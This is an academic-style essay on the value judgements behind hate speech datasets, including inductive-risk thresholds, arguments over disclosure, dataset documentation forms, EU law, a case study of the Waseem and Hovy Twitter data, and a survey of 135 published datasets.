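Still, Wang and colleagues are too quick to set shared benchmarks aside. If every classifier is tested on its own curator's concept, nobody can tell which is better at a task they have in common. Curators could label some of their posts under a shared definition as well as their own, which would give researchers a common test and show them how much the results depend on the definition. In *Position*, a paper about machine learning data in general, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) similarly recommend that researchers construct several sets of reference labels for the same problem and compare the results.

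### Separating hate from offence

Another objection is that hate speech only seems to depend on personal values because researchers confuse it with offence. In *Subjective Isms?*, Amanda Cercas Curry, Gavin Abercrombie and Zeerak Talat argue that a culture defines what counts as racism, sexism and other "isms", whereas offence is an individual experience. For them, a statement is hate speech if it contains a stereotype about a group, whether or not a particular reader is offended.

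Offensiveness and stereotyping do not always occur together. An American may be deeply offended to see the national flag burned, but the act involves no stereotype about a group. The claim that "women need to be protected" offends few people, but it contains a stereotype, so Cercas Curry and colleagues would still flag it. They would also flag claims that present a stereotype as biology, such as the idea that women are naturally more nurturing than men. They treat whether a statement is hateful as a separate question from whether a forum should allow it, since an academic study of slurs has to print them.

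On this view, asking annotators "Is this hateful?" invites them to report how offended they feel. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend separately asking whether the text refers to a stereotype. Two people who disagree about how offensive a post is can both be right, but if they disagree about whether it contains a stereotype, one of them may lack the knowledge to recognise it. A curator who averaged their answers about the stereotype would then be counting a lack of knowledge as a valid opinion.

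The separation is an improvement because it makes part of the labelling a factual matter. Researchers can study which stereotypes exist in a culture, and people often recognise stereotypes they don't believe. But defining hate speech by stereotypes is still a value judgement, and other scholars reject it. In *Does hate speech express hate?*, the philosopher Teresa Marques argues that hate speech is prejudicial because it expresses hatred. A kindly meant remark about protecting women would be hate speech under the stereotype rule, but it's hard to see how it could be under her account.

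An appeal to culture also leaves open whose norms count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007), Rickert, the philosopher from whom Weber took the idea of value-relevance, tried to secure objectivity by assuming that every culture has values that all its members accept, and that any unbiased historian would agree on what they are. The entry calls both assumptions highly questionable. They look even less plausible for hate speech, which people within one country argue about constantly.

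Cercas Curry and colleagues describe cultural norms as fuzzy at the edges, call for continuing negotiation with the communities concerned, and concede that it may be impossible to apply a scheme based on agreed norms to every case. A curator who follows their advice will have less personal discretion over each label, but will still have to decide which communities to consult and what to do when they disagree.

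### The judgements affect the conclusions

According to the argument from inductive risk (the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence), value judgements affect what researchers conclude, as well as which posts a curator finds interesting. Other researchers therefore can't ignore them.

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

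In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to how scientists first describe their evidence. In one of her cases, different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of livers from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Pathologists who tend to call borderline slides cancerous make dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary regulation, while those who tend to call them harmless risk leaving people exposed. Annotators are in a similar position when they label a borderline post.

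Suppose a curator has fixed her definition of hate speech and thinks that a text has probability *p* of meeting it. Labelling a harmless text hateful (a false alarm) has a loss of C_fp, and labelling a hateful text harmless (a miss) has a loss of C_fn. Correct labels have no loss.

If she labels the text hateful, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. If she labels it harmless, the expected cost is *p* × C_fn. "Hateful" is the better label when

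(1 − *p*) × C_fp < *p* × C_fn.

Adding *p* × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < *p* × (C_fp + C_fn), and therefore

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. The curator should then label a text hateful whenever the chance of hate is above 20%, even if the text is probably harmless. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The threshold is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad, so a curator who uses a majority vote, and treats the share of votes as a probability, is giving both mistakes equal weight.

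An invented collection of 200 posts shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20 posts each have a 0.9 probability of being hateful, 40 have a probability of 0.5, 40 have 0.3, and 100 have 0.05. The table gives the results to expect on average.

| | Threshold of 0.2 | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled hateful | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 50 | 2 |
| Misses | 5 | 37 |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 4 | 70 | 150 |
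| Total cost if a false alarm costs 4 and a miss costs 1 | 205 | 45 |

Each threshold is clearly better when the mistakes it was designed to avoid are the more harmful ones. But a journalist who used the first set of labels would report that half the posts were hateful, while one who used the second would report 10%. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the probabilities imply that about 55 posts, or 27.5%, are hateful. A reader who doesn't know which mistakes the curator wanted to avoid could easily assume that either figure measures how much hate speech is on the platform, when it also reflects her choice of threshold.

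This has happened in a less controversial field. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its curators labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, which is a sensible precaution for people who might eat them. However, the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms these were, so researchers can no longer tell how much of what a classifier learned about poisonous mushrooms came from those of unknown edibility.

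### Whose costs, and which uncertainty?

The costs in the formula are controversial because they fall on different people. A false alarm can silence someone who did nothing wrong, while a miss leaves the target of the abuse unprotected. The harm may also come from many posts together. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares public hate speech to a slow-acting poison that accumulates "here and there, word by word". If he is right, the harm from one miss depends on how many others there are, and no fixed number can represent it.

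Mary Kate McGowan argues that some hate speech is itself an act of discrimination, comparable to a "Whites Only" sign in a hotel, so the case for restricting it doesn't depend on weighing its later harms. Her argument may help people decide what to prohibit, but it doesn't remove inductive risk, because annotators can still be unsure whether an ambiguous post is such an act.

Douglas also held that values may help determine how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. A curator who worries about missed abuse can justify a low threshold, but she can't justify labelling harmless posts as hateful to make the platform look worse than it is.

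The formula also covers only one kind of uncertainty. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous texts from texts that support several valid opinions. "I will take this bitch out" is ambiguous because the speaker may mean a woman or a dog. More context would settle it, and until then a curator can estimate a probability and apply a threshold. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. No further information about the speaker would answer that question. Someone has to answer it in the definition of hate speech before a curator can use the formula.

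### Could curators leave the decision to others?

Gregor Betz answered this argument in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements if they hedge their claims carefully enough. A climate scientist who isn't sure how much the world will warm can report a range, or say only that an outcome is possible. The hedged claim may be so well supported that nobody could reasonably worry about accepting it. Politicians can then decide what to do about the remaining uncertainty.

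A curator who took this advice would publish each annotator's answer, along with the definition and the instructions. She would claim only that these people gave these answers to this question, not that any post is hateful. The platform could then choose its own threshold. In the invented collection above, a researcher who had the probabilities could have calculated the correct share of hateful posts. This is good advice for many datasets, and it shows that curators can leave some of their judgements to other people.

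Annotators have already made some of the value judgements by the time a curator receives their labels. An annotator who is 40% sure that a post is hateful still has to choose an answer, and her choice depends partly on whether she is more worried about mislabelling a harmless post or missing a hateful one. If two of five annotators call a post hateful, the split may reflect different attitudes to these mistakes as well as different readings of the post. A curator could ask annotators how sure they are, or let them answer "unsure", but she would then have to decide how to explain those options to them.

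Hedging also gives no reason to accept or reject the definition. "Four of five annotators thought this post met our definition" is a safe claim even if the definition leaves out a group that most people would include. Anyone who trains a classifier on the data will still use that definition. Betz's curator would therefore disclose a great deal, including the definition and the disagreement between annotators, but would have no duty to explain why she chose that definition over others. The main question about disclosure is whether she should explain that choice.

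### Arguments for disclosure

Weber argued that researchers may express value judgements if they accept two duties. They must keep their readers, and themselves, aware of the standards behind a judgement, and they must make clear where the researcher stops speaking and "the evaluating and acting person" begins. A curator would find the second duty hard to fulfil for every label, because calling a text "hateful" both describes and condemns it. She could fulfil it for the dataset as a whole by explaining which parts of her definition describe a text and which express her view of what is wrong with it.

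In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), the feminist philosopher of science Sandra Harding argued that scientists, by criticising one another, tend to catch the biases on which they differ but miss the assumptions they all share. She proposed "strong objectivity", in which researchers study their own assumptions as critically as they study their subject, and start their questions from the lives of disadvantaged people. For example, a team of young curators might all regard the post "I hate boomers" as a joke. Under Harding's approach, they would talk to older people who have lost work because of their age before deciding how to label it.

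*Subjective Isms?* uses Harding's standpoint theory to make the stronger claim that annotators are largely competent only within their own lived experience. It cites a study in which white annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. It recommends recruiting people with relevant experience or expertise, and letting other annotators say when they don't know enough to label a post. It also accepts that belonging to the targeted group may not be enough. Harding would agree, since she thought people achieve a standpoint through reflection and political effort. Her theory therefore gives curators more reason to consult people and question their own assumptions than to publish their own demographic characteristics.

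Donna Haraway, in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), attacked the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. She thought that all knowledge comes from a limited position, and that researchers become more objective when they take responsibility for theirs. She also rejected relativism, because treating all positions as equal lets researchers avoid that responsibility too. She would have curators say which targets of abuse their dataset can and can't be expected to cover. They might write that they treated contempt for an age group as a joke, that nobody on the team was over 40, and that users should not rely on the labels to study ageism.

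Anna Alexandrova's argument in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* applies most directly to datasets. She describes "mixed claims", which are empirical claims about something that researchers can only define by making a value judgement. "Unemployment reduces well-being" is one example, because any measure of well-being assumes something about what makes a life go well. "Hate speech rose after the election" is another. Without the value judgement, the claim would be about something else, such as how often people used certain words, which might not be what anyone wanted to know.

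Alexandrova therefore asks researchers to keep mixed claims but disclose their value premises, check whether people disagree about those premises, and consult those whom the research affects. For "I hate boomers", a curator would write down that she had to decide whether age is a protected characteristic, find out whether other definitions include it, and ask both older people and people who post such jokes. Disclosing her premise is only the first step, because the later steps might lead her to change it.

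Curators also have a practical reason to disclose their judgements, one that doesn't depend on moral values. People who reuse a dataset can misinterpret it if they don't know how it was made. Högberg and colleagues cite medical scans whose undocumented processing had made a task artificially easy. The resulting model's performance fell by 47% when researchers applied it to new scans. Högberg and colleagues accept that documentation takes work, but think people need it to use datasets in the right contexts. Their argument is convincing for decisions that later users couldn't discover from the data, but less so for a full account of the curators' convictions, which might take weeks to write and which few users may need.

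### Arguments against disclosure

Stephen John argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that transparency can mislead the public. Many people have a false picture of how science works. They may think, for example, that good scientists never let values influence their conclusions. When they learn that scientists work differently, they lose trust in research that deserves it. John discusses the emails that hackers took from climate scientists in 2009, in which readers could mistake ordinary scientific practice for misconduct.

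A curator might admit that her definition of hate speech excludes white people as targets because she thinks hate speech is mainly a problem for groups with less power. A newspaper might then report that a company has built its political opinions into its filter. Another curator could apply the same rule without disclosing it and look neutral by comparison. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the more open curator may be criticised for her honesty, and the public may place more trust in the less transparent dataset.

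John's argument is weaker against documentation written for other researchers. Someone choosing training data needs to know about excluded groups, and is less likely to think that any definition is free of values. Applied to datasets, his view would allow a curator to give such users a full record while judging public statements by whether they help people trust reliable work and distrust the rest. But she can't easily keep the two audiences apart, because a dataset paper is usually public and the people whose posts a classifier removes have a strong interest in reading it.

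In other work, John has suggested that scientists who speak to a varied public should use fixed, demanding standards of evidence, so that people with different values can all rely on what they say. A curator who followed this advice might label a post hateful only when the case was very strong. People who fear censorship could then trust her positive labels, but she would miss many hateful posts, so people who fear abuse could not trust her negative ones. Readers would need to know her standard to interpret the labels.

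Andrew Schroeder objects to disclosure for a different reason. In *Democratic Values* (2021), he argues that knowing a scientist's values often does little for people who don't share them, because they can't work out what the results would have been under their own. This is a serious problem for hate speech data. A reader may learn that a curator left out age, but someone would have to find and relabel the relevant posts and retrain the classifier to see how it would behave with age included.

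Schroeder proposes that scientists should generally base such decisions on democratic values, meaning those of the public or its representatives. People then have a reason to accept the results even when they were outvoted, much as they accept a law they opposed. A curator would look for these values in a statute, a public consultation or a representative survey. A Dutch curator could turn to the criminal law described earlier, which does not list age, and label "I hate boomers" as not hateful, whatever her own view.

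This would stop a handful of researchers from imposing their opinions on millions of users. It works best when a dataset serves one country with a clear law. It's harder to apply in the United States, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a notable exception among developed democracies because it has no hate speech legislation. It's harder still on a platform with users in a hundred countries.

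Democratic values are also especially difficult to rely on when the subject is prejudice, because a majority that holds a minority in contempt may not regard its own remarks as hateful. The encyclopedia raises the same concern about definitions based on social norms of civility, since a minority with little influence over those norms has no fair say in setting the limits. Schroeder recognises the problem and would exclude some values, such as racist ones, before scientists use them. But someone has to decide which values to exclude, and in a hate speech dataset this is close to the decision the curator was trying to hand over.

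A curator who follows Schroeder would also need to keep a record, because readers can't check that she used the public's values unless she states which public she meant, how she learned its views and which of them she set aside. She would have less reason to describe her own convictions, except where the law or the survey didn't settle a question and she had to decide it herself.

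## What does reflexive documentation contain?

A curator who wants to explain her judgements can start from one of several published forms for describing datasets. These forms include detailed questions about texts and annotators, but few about curators. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* observed in 2021 that such guidelines generally don't help curators put a dataset's values into words. It also found that the creators of computer vision datasets tend to value impartiality over positionality, so many of them may not have noticed that this help was missing.

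### Questions about curators in existing forms

Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement in 2018 in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. They drew on psychology and medicine, where researchers describe the people they studied so that readers can judge how far the results apply to others. Two of the data statement's nine parts therefore cover age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class, one for the people who wrote or spoke the texts and the other for the annotators.

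Bender and Friedman use "curator" only for someone who selects texts. They put the people who write annotation guidelines in the part about annotators, and mention curators' demographics only as an example of what might go under "Other". Their form has a part for the goals behind the selection of texts, but none for the definition of the labels. A curator could fill it in by reporting that a 35-year-old woman with a linguistics degree wrote the guidelines, without saying what the guidelines count as hate.

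McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe in *Data Statements* how they revised the form after a May 2020 workshop, which drew 38 practitioners from 16 countries and covered 29 datasets. Participants interviewed one another about their datasets, and the team concluded that an outsider's questions are a good way to draw out the right level of detail. The team also described its own stance, noting that all three researchers work in the United States and had helped to develop such forms before.

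McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, set out Version 3 of the data statement, which has 17 parts. It begins with each curator's name, affiliation and role, so that readers know who is responsible. Curators also give the dataset's purpose, their reasons for choosing each keyword or filter, their funding and any conflicts of interest. A link to the annotation guidelines lets readers find the definition of hate. However, Version 3 has no part for the curators' stance, and "Other" no longer includes the suggestion about their demographics.

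In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) modelled their datasheets on those used in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics. Curators state who created the dataset, on whose behalf, with what funding and for what purpose. Gebru and colleagues hope the questions will make curators reflect on their assumptions, and recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data. However, the question about labels requires only a description.

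*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) encourages people who use datasets to find out which assumptions, theories and stereotypes are built into a dataset's structure, and notes that datasheets and research papers often answer such questions. But a datasheet will include this information only if the curator has volunteered more than the form requests.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a form for documenting datasets that crowdworkers label, comes closest to asking about value judgements. Curators state which parts of the task are subjective, what they assume about annotators, which perspectives they want to favour and which would be harmful to include. They also publish their exact instructions and explain how they chose the wording.

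In a worked example, Díaz and colleagues imagine curators who need toxicity labels for 20,000 tweets. The curators favour annotators who have experienced online harassment, and expect that these annotators may be more likely to call a tweet toxic. They also want to keep out members of hateful communities, so they pick several tweets they all consider unambiguously toxic and exclude any annotator who disagrees.

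A reader of this example learns a lot about the curators' values, but not who the curators are or why they agreed about the test tweets. If one of those tweets had attacked men, the test could have excluded people just for defining toxicity differently.

| Form | Information about curators | Reasons for their choices |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement, 2018 | Demographics and training of guideline writers; curators' demographics optional | Goals in selecting texts |
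| Data statement, Version 3 | Names, affiliations, roles and conflicts of interest; demographics and training of guideline writers | Purpose; reasons for topics, keywords and filters |
| Datasheet | Team, organisation and funder | Purpose; why a sample is unrepresentative |
| CrowdWorkSheets | None | Choice of wording; perspectives to favour or exclude |

A curator whose definition of hate speech excludes men and white people could complete any of these forms without defending that decision. Avoiding a defence would be hardest with CrowdWorkSheets, because she would have to publish the rule and explain its wording. But she could explain the wording by writing that she had tested it on a few annotators and found it clear.

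*QUINTA* (2025) proposes that AI researchers examine their own role at every stage, from designing a task to interpreting results. Its author reports that she trained mainly as a computer scientist, learned Black feminist theory and queer studies through activism, and centres her work on the #MeToo movement in the United States. The last detail is probably the most useful to other researchers, because the framework may need changes elsewhere.

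### Clients and annotators

Most of these forms list the people who made a dataset without showing that some of them gave orders to others. Miceli and colleagues argue that the datasheet question "who created this dataset?" is not enough to reveal these hierarchies or their effects.

One company in the study, based in Bulgaria, collected pictures of faces for a client in Western Europe. The client wanted five ethnicities: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The company's founder thought it "very debatable" whether these could classify people around the world, but nobody negotiated the categories. The client sent written instructions, project managers briefed the workers, and the workers collected the pictures. A datasheet could describe this process accurately and still leave out the founder's doubts.

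Hate speech datasets can have a similar hierarchy even when there is no client, because annotators have little power to change the curators' rules. A reflexive account would state whether annotators could object to the guidelines and whether their objections changed anything.

Miceli and colleagues take their idea of reflexivity from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who identified three sources of bias in research. The first is the researcher's social position, which positionality statements usually cover. The second is the habits of an academic discipline. These may matter more for hate speech data, because computer scientists often work on tasks with one right answer per item, and a team may take a majority vote without seeing it as a decision. The third is the belief that researchers stand outside what they study. Curators show this bias if they call their labels "ground truth", as though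 they had found the labels in the posts.

Miceli and colleagues compared six earlier documentation efforts and found that only one included the reasons behind labelling categories and only one included workplace hierarchies. They did not produce their own documentation form, but planned to develop guidelines later with people in the industry. They caution that their findings come from particular companies and may not apply to others.

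Their interviews suggest why companies might resist. An intern at the Bulgarian company thought the company would document its work more openly "if the customer demands it", but had never heard of a customer who did. An analyst at the other company, in Argentina, said that if a client bought eighty hours of work, spending twenty of them on documentation would not be profitable.

Documentation can also harm annotators. The Argentine company records who was responsible for each mistake, even if the team corrects it before the client notices. A hate speech dataset that names everyone who disagreed with the guidelines could expose annotators to the same kind of monitoring, so curators should publish the disagreements without the names.

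### Legal duties

Customers might demand more documentation if the law required it. In the European Union, the most relevant rule is Article 10 of the AI Act (2024), which covers the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems. Companies that provide these systems must address how they collected and labelled the data, and what they assumed about what the data are supposed to measure. One such assumption would be that only vulnerable groups can be targets of hate speech.

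However, most hate speech classifiers fall outside Article 10. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and some police work, but not content moderation. A classifier might come under the rules if the police used it to profile suspects.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Neither date affects an ordinary platform filter. Even for high-risk systems, the technical documentation is for regulators, not the public.

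The Digital Services Act (2022) requires all but the smallest platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. An accuracy figure measures how often a classifier agrees with a set of labels, but the Act does not specifically require platforms to explain who chose the definition behind those labels.

Miceli and colleagues suggest that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may already encourage some reflection when a dataset contains personal data. But they warn that companies may treat a duty to document as an administrative exercise. A company could comply with a rule to document its assumptions by listing only those that nobody would question.

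### The data statement for a Twitter dataset

Bender and Friedman tried out their form by writing a data statement for both stages of a hate speech dataset built by Zeerak Waseem, who now publishes as Zeerak Talat. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) labelled 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) then collected labels from activists and crowdworkers for 6,909 tweets, 4,033 of them new, to compare the two groups.

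The data statement is most revealing about the search terms. Waseem and Hovy had written that they began with a manual search for common slurs and terms about minorities. According to the statement, the first terms came from feminist Facebook groups, and the researchers added others based on the resulting tweets and their own intuition.

The final list has 17 terms, including "feminazi", "immigrant", "islam terrorism" and "MKR" (the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*). About 23% of the tweets in the dataset react to that show, and Islam is the main subject of the racist tweets. Someone who wants to detect racism against Black people can tell from these details that the dataset is probably a poor choice, even though one of its labels is "racism".

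The data statement also describes the annotators in the second stage. The only information available about the 1,065 crowdworkers is their countries of residence, which were mainly in Europe, South America and North America. Waseem chose the 16 experts for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which studies how forms of oppression such as racism and sexism combine. Thirteen were women, eleven were white Europeans and fifteen were native speakers of Danish. Readers may therefore question how well the experts understood jokes about an Australian cooking show.

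These details reduce the experts' privacy. In the 2016 paper, Waseem treated all the experts as a single entity to protect them. The data statement doesn't link anyone to particular labels, but it reports that one expert was South Asian and that one spoke Arabic and Danish natively. Acquaintances could probably identify them in a group of 16 activists. McMillan-Major and Bender now recommend giving ranges when a group is small.

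The data statement's largest omission is the people who labelled most of the tweets. Waseem and Hovy labelled the first 16,914 themselves, but the annotator section describes only the activists and crowdworkers. The statement also gives no details about whoever wrote the guidelines, although Bender and Friedman ask for these details, and the entry under "Other" is "N/A".

The original paper describes the outside reviewer who checked the labels as a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies and a "non-activist feminist". The only comparable detail it gives about the two researchers whose work she checked is their university.

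The data statement also omits the original paper's list of eleven criteria that Waseem and Hovy used to identify hate speech. It mentions that the dataset includes tweets from a few prolific users, but not that nine accounts wrote all 1,972 of the racist tweets in the first stage, which the original paper also reported.

Bender and Friedman also wrote a short version of the statement for researchers to include whenever they use the dataset. It mentions the experts' training and the high proportion of hate speech, but not the cooking show, the focus on Islam or the Facebook groups. Anyone who read only the short version would miss the facts most likely to put them off using the dataset.

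Timing may explain some of the omissions. Bender and Friedman prepared the statement from conversations with Waseem between February and April 2018, nearly two years after the first paper, and Waseem approved the result. Bender and Friedman accept that statements written afterwards may be incomplete, because memories are imperfect and curators may no longer be available. But the eleven criteria are missing because the form had no place for them. Anyone could have copied them from the paper, so imperfect memory can't explain their absence.

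### A fuller record of three decisions

The table below shows what a fuller record of the first stage might look like. It uses only the two papers and the data statement, and "not stated" marks information found in none of them. The last two rows are inferences from the curators' choices, since the curators did not discuss these points in this form.

| | Search terms | Definition | Tweets with little context |
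|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice made** | Search for 17 terms, with some early suggestions from feminist Facebook groups | Eleven criteria, six of which apply only to minorities | Label many of them sexist |
| **Alternatives rejected** | Equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets; others not stated | Slurs alone; others not stated | "Neither", which the reviewer tended to choose; others not stated |
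| **Reason** | To make the data realistic and include harmless uses of the same words; reason for asking feminist groups not stated | Hate speech often contains no slurs; reason for singling out minorities only partly stated | Not stated |
| **Frame of reference** | Feminist groups' suggestions and the researchers' intuition | Critical race theory, an essay on white privilege and "common sense" | Not stated for this decision |
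| **Who is affected** | People whose abusers use other words | Members of dominant groups; people who criticise minorities | Women abused in ambiguous tweets; people who were rude for other reasons |
| **How to check** | Retrain without the cooking-show tweets; test on tweets collected without keywords | Relabel a sample under a definition that covers every group | Relabel these tweets with an "unsure" option |

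#### Search terms

Waseem and Hovy gave a sensible reason for collecting tweets by keyword. The search returned harmless tweets that contained the same words as hateful ones, such as a tweet that used "Muslims" while opposing a ban on Muslim immigration. A classifier needs such examples to learn that these words alone don't make a tweet hateful.

Their other reason is weaker. They chose not to balance the classes so that the data would be as realistic as possible, but 5,355 of the 16,914 tweets (about 32%) are racist or sexist, more than ten times the estimate of under 3% for Twitter as a whole. The data statement corrects the impression that the data is realistic by describing the tweets as "selected to contain a high prevalence of hate speech".

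A user could check the effect of the cooking show by training one classifier on all the tweets and another on all except those about the show, then testing both on sexist tweets about other subjects. Waseem and Hovy's classifier may partly have learned to recognise a contestant's name. One of the tweets they considered sexist addresses a contestant called Kat, and "kat" was among the sequences of letters that the classifier most strongly associated with sexism.

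If tweets by one of the nine accounts appear in both the training and the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising that person's habits. A user should therefore run another test that keeps all of an account's tweets in either the training data or the test data. With so few accounts, however, the result would depend heavily on which of them were in the test data.

To find out what the search terms missed, a user could use *HateDay* (2024), a dataset that represents a day on Twitter. Its curators did not use Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria, so the user would first have to relabel a sample of its tweets by those criteria. Otherwise, a poor score might be due to the difference in definitions rather than the keywords.

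#### Definition

The original paper is more open about its frame of reference than many dataset papers. Waseem and Hovy derived some of their criteria from an essay by Peggy McIntosh that lists everyday advantages of being white, such as safety and being sure of an audience. They reversed these advantages to find ways people oppress minorities. For example, the criterion that a tweet "seeks to silence a minority" appears to reverse the advantage of having an audience.

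"Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?" (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) takes some of its criteria for hate speech from Peggy McIntosh's essay on white privilege and the rest from "common sense", but does not say which came from which. Readers can examine McIntosh's essay and disagree with it, but they can't examine two researchers' common sense, so a reflexive record would mark the source of each criterion.

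An annotator who followed the criteria would probably label "white men are trash" as neither racist nor sexist, because it contains no slur and doesn't attack a minority. The criteria also cover anyone who "criticizes a minority (without a well founded argument)". To apply that rule, annotators have to judge the quality of an argument about, say, immigration, and their own politics may well influence their judgement.

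Waseem and Hovy also counted support for the hashtag #BanIslam as a sign of hate speech. A curator who followed Dutch law, which distinguishes between believers and beliefs, might disagree.

To see how much the definition matters, a user could have annotators label a few hundred randomly chosen tweets twice, once under the original criteria and once under a definition that covers every group. The sample should include tweets labelled "neither", because most of the additional hate under a broader definition would be there. The share of labels that changed would give a rough estimate of the effect, though only for tweets collected with the search terms.

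#### Tweets with little context

The third decision concerns tweets that lacked context, which Waseem and Hovy often preferred to call sexist. For example, they labelled "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" sexist, but the outside reviewer did not. Waseem and Hovy reported that 85% of all disagreements were about sexism and that 98% of the reviewer's changes were to "neither".

One would expect this preference from curators who think missing abuse is worse than a false alarm. But these curators did not give that reason, and they may have had another, such as having read more of the conversation around the show. They also did not explain how they settled the disagreements, so readers can't tell whose label the lemon tarts tweet finally received.

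Waseem also disclosed in the second paper that the reviewer had checked only the tweets the authors had labelled as hate speech, so she could reject their labels but could not point out hate they had missed. Waseem concluded that the first dataset "may suffer from personal bias". This disclosure is useful reflexive documentation, but someone who downloaded the data and read only the original paper would not have seen it.

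The activists and crowdworkers in the second stage labelled 2,876 of the same tweets as Waseem and Hovy, so their labels can serve as a check on the pair's judgements. Waseem and Hovy had labelled only 95 of these tweets as sexist and one as racist, so the overlap can provide some evidence about their judgements of sexism, but almost none about racism.

A fuller check would require new annotators to relabel the ambiguous tweets, with the option to answer "unsure". The user could then see how a classifier's results changed if those tweets counted as sexist, counted as harmless or were left out. Waseem and Hovy published only tweet identifiers and labels, so the user would have to retrieve the texts and could not recover tweets their authors had deleted.

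#### Writing the record in time

An entry in such a record can be short. In the second stage, Waseem added the label "both" for tweets that were racist and sexist, and explained that a combination of oppressions can differ from each one alone. The explanation takes two sentences and cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. From it, readers can learn what changed, why, and which body of scholarship the decision came from.

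The harder task is to record reasons before people forget them. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting a data statement before collecting any data and revising it as the work proceeds. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) describes how the organisers of World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food from different cultures, documented their work as they built it. From November 2023 to April 2024, they kept planning documents and a shared file in which they discussed feedback from the communities involved. Four of them also sent voice messages to a colleague, who replied with follow-up questions.

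Such notes are too long and too private to publish in full, but they let curators check their later explanations against what they thought at the time. Without them, a curator explaining an old decision may give a tidier reason than the one she had. For the lemon tarts tweet, one line written on the day of the disagreement could have recorded why the authors saw sexism, why the reviewer did not, and which label they kept.

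## How much do published datasets disclose?

Most curators report how they found their texts, but more than half report nothing about who labelled them. Wang and colleagues found this by reviewing the papers behind 135 datasets in 36 languages. They started from the Hate Speech Dataset Catalogue, a list of 124 papers that researchers maintain together. Because the catalogue has few entries from after 2023, they added the results of three Google Scholar searches in January and February 2025. They looked only at the first three pages of results, so they probably missed recent datasets that rank lower.

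They searched for general words such as "hateful", "offensive" and "harassment", and left out "racism" and "sexism" to avoid favouring particular kinds of hate. Their one-sentence explanation includes the choice, the alternative and the reason, which they also ask curators to record.

### What 135 datasets report

Wang and colleagues searched each paper for an explicit definition, with wording such as "we define hate speech as". They found no definition for 23 datasets, one adopted from earlier work for 71 and a new one for 41. A reader can learn from an adopted definition what the labels are supposed to mean, but not whether the curators considered any others. Many definitions are also vague about who can be a target, since only about 60% name the basis for hate, such as race or religion.

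The table shows how many datasets lack other kinds of information.

| Information | Datasets for which it is missing or unclear (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Goal | 1 |
| How the curators selected texts | 4 |
| Definition | 23 |
| Number of annotators per text | 23 |
| How the curators settled disagreements | 31 |
| Quality checks | 69 |
| Annotator demographics | 78 |

The figure for goals overstates disclosure, because Wang and colleagues inferred some goals from context. Small differences between the other figures are unreliable, since a few counts in the paper's text do not match its tables. For example, the number of datasets that report annotators' education is 18 in the text and 27 in a table.

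Curators are most open about how they selected data. They selected it by keyword for 73 datasets, by page or forum for 26 and by user for 25, and they combined several methods for 47. More than half of the datasets therefore depend at least partly on a list of keywords. Wang and colleagues did not count how many curators explained why they chose those words.

Disagreements between annotators are harder to trace. To handle them, curators used a majority vote for 48 datasets, brought in more annotators for 27, held meetings for 8 and discarded disputed texts for 9. For the 31 datasets with no information about this, a reader can't tell whether a "hateful" label reflects a vote or one person's decision.

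For about half of the datasets, the papers describe quality checks unclearly or not at all. For ten datasets, the curators met with annotators and refined the guidelines as a result. This check is close to reflexivity because the curators reconsidered their own rules, although they may not have discussed the values behind them.

Only 14 papers report that an ethics committee approved the research or exempted it from review. Another 27 discuss ethics without mentioning a review. The most common subject is anonymity, followed by possible misuse of the data and the well-being of annotators and researchers. These discussions are about protecting people and do not cover how to define hate.

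Curators may have taken a step that their original paper doesn't report. Wang and colleagues list HateXplain among the datasets without a definition, but its annotation guidelines defined each category. They also list Waseem's second dataset among those without annotator demographics, but Bender and Friedman's later data statement describes its expert annotators. The counts are best read as a measure of what someone would learn from the original paper, which may be all a busy user reads.

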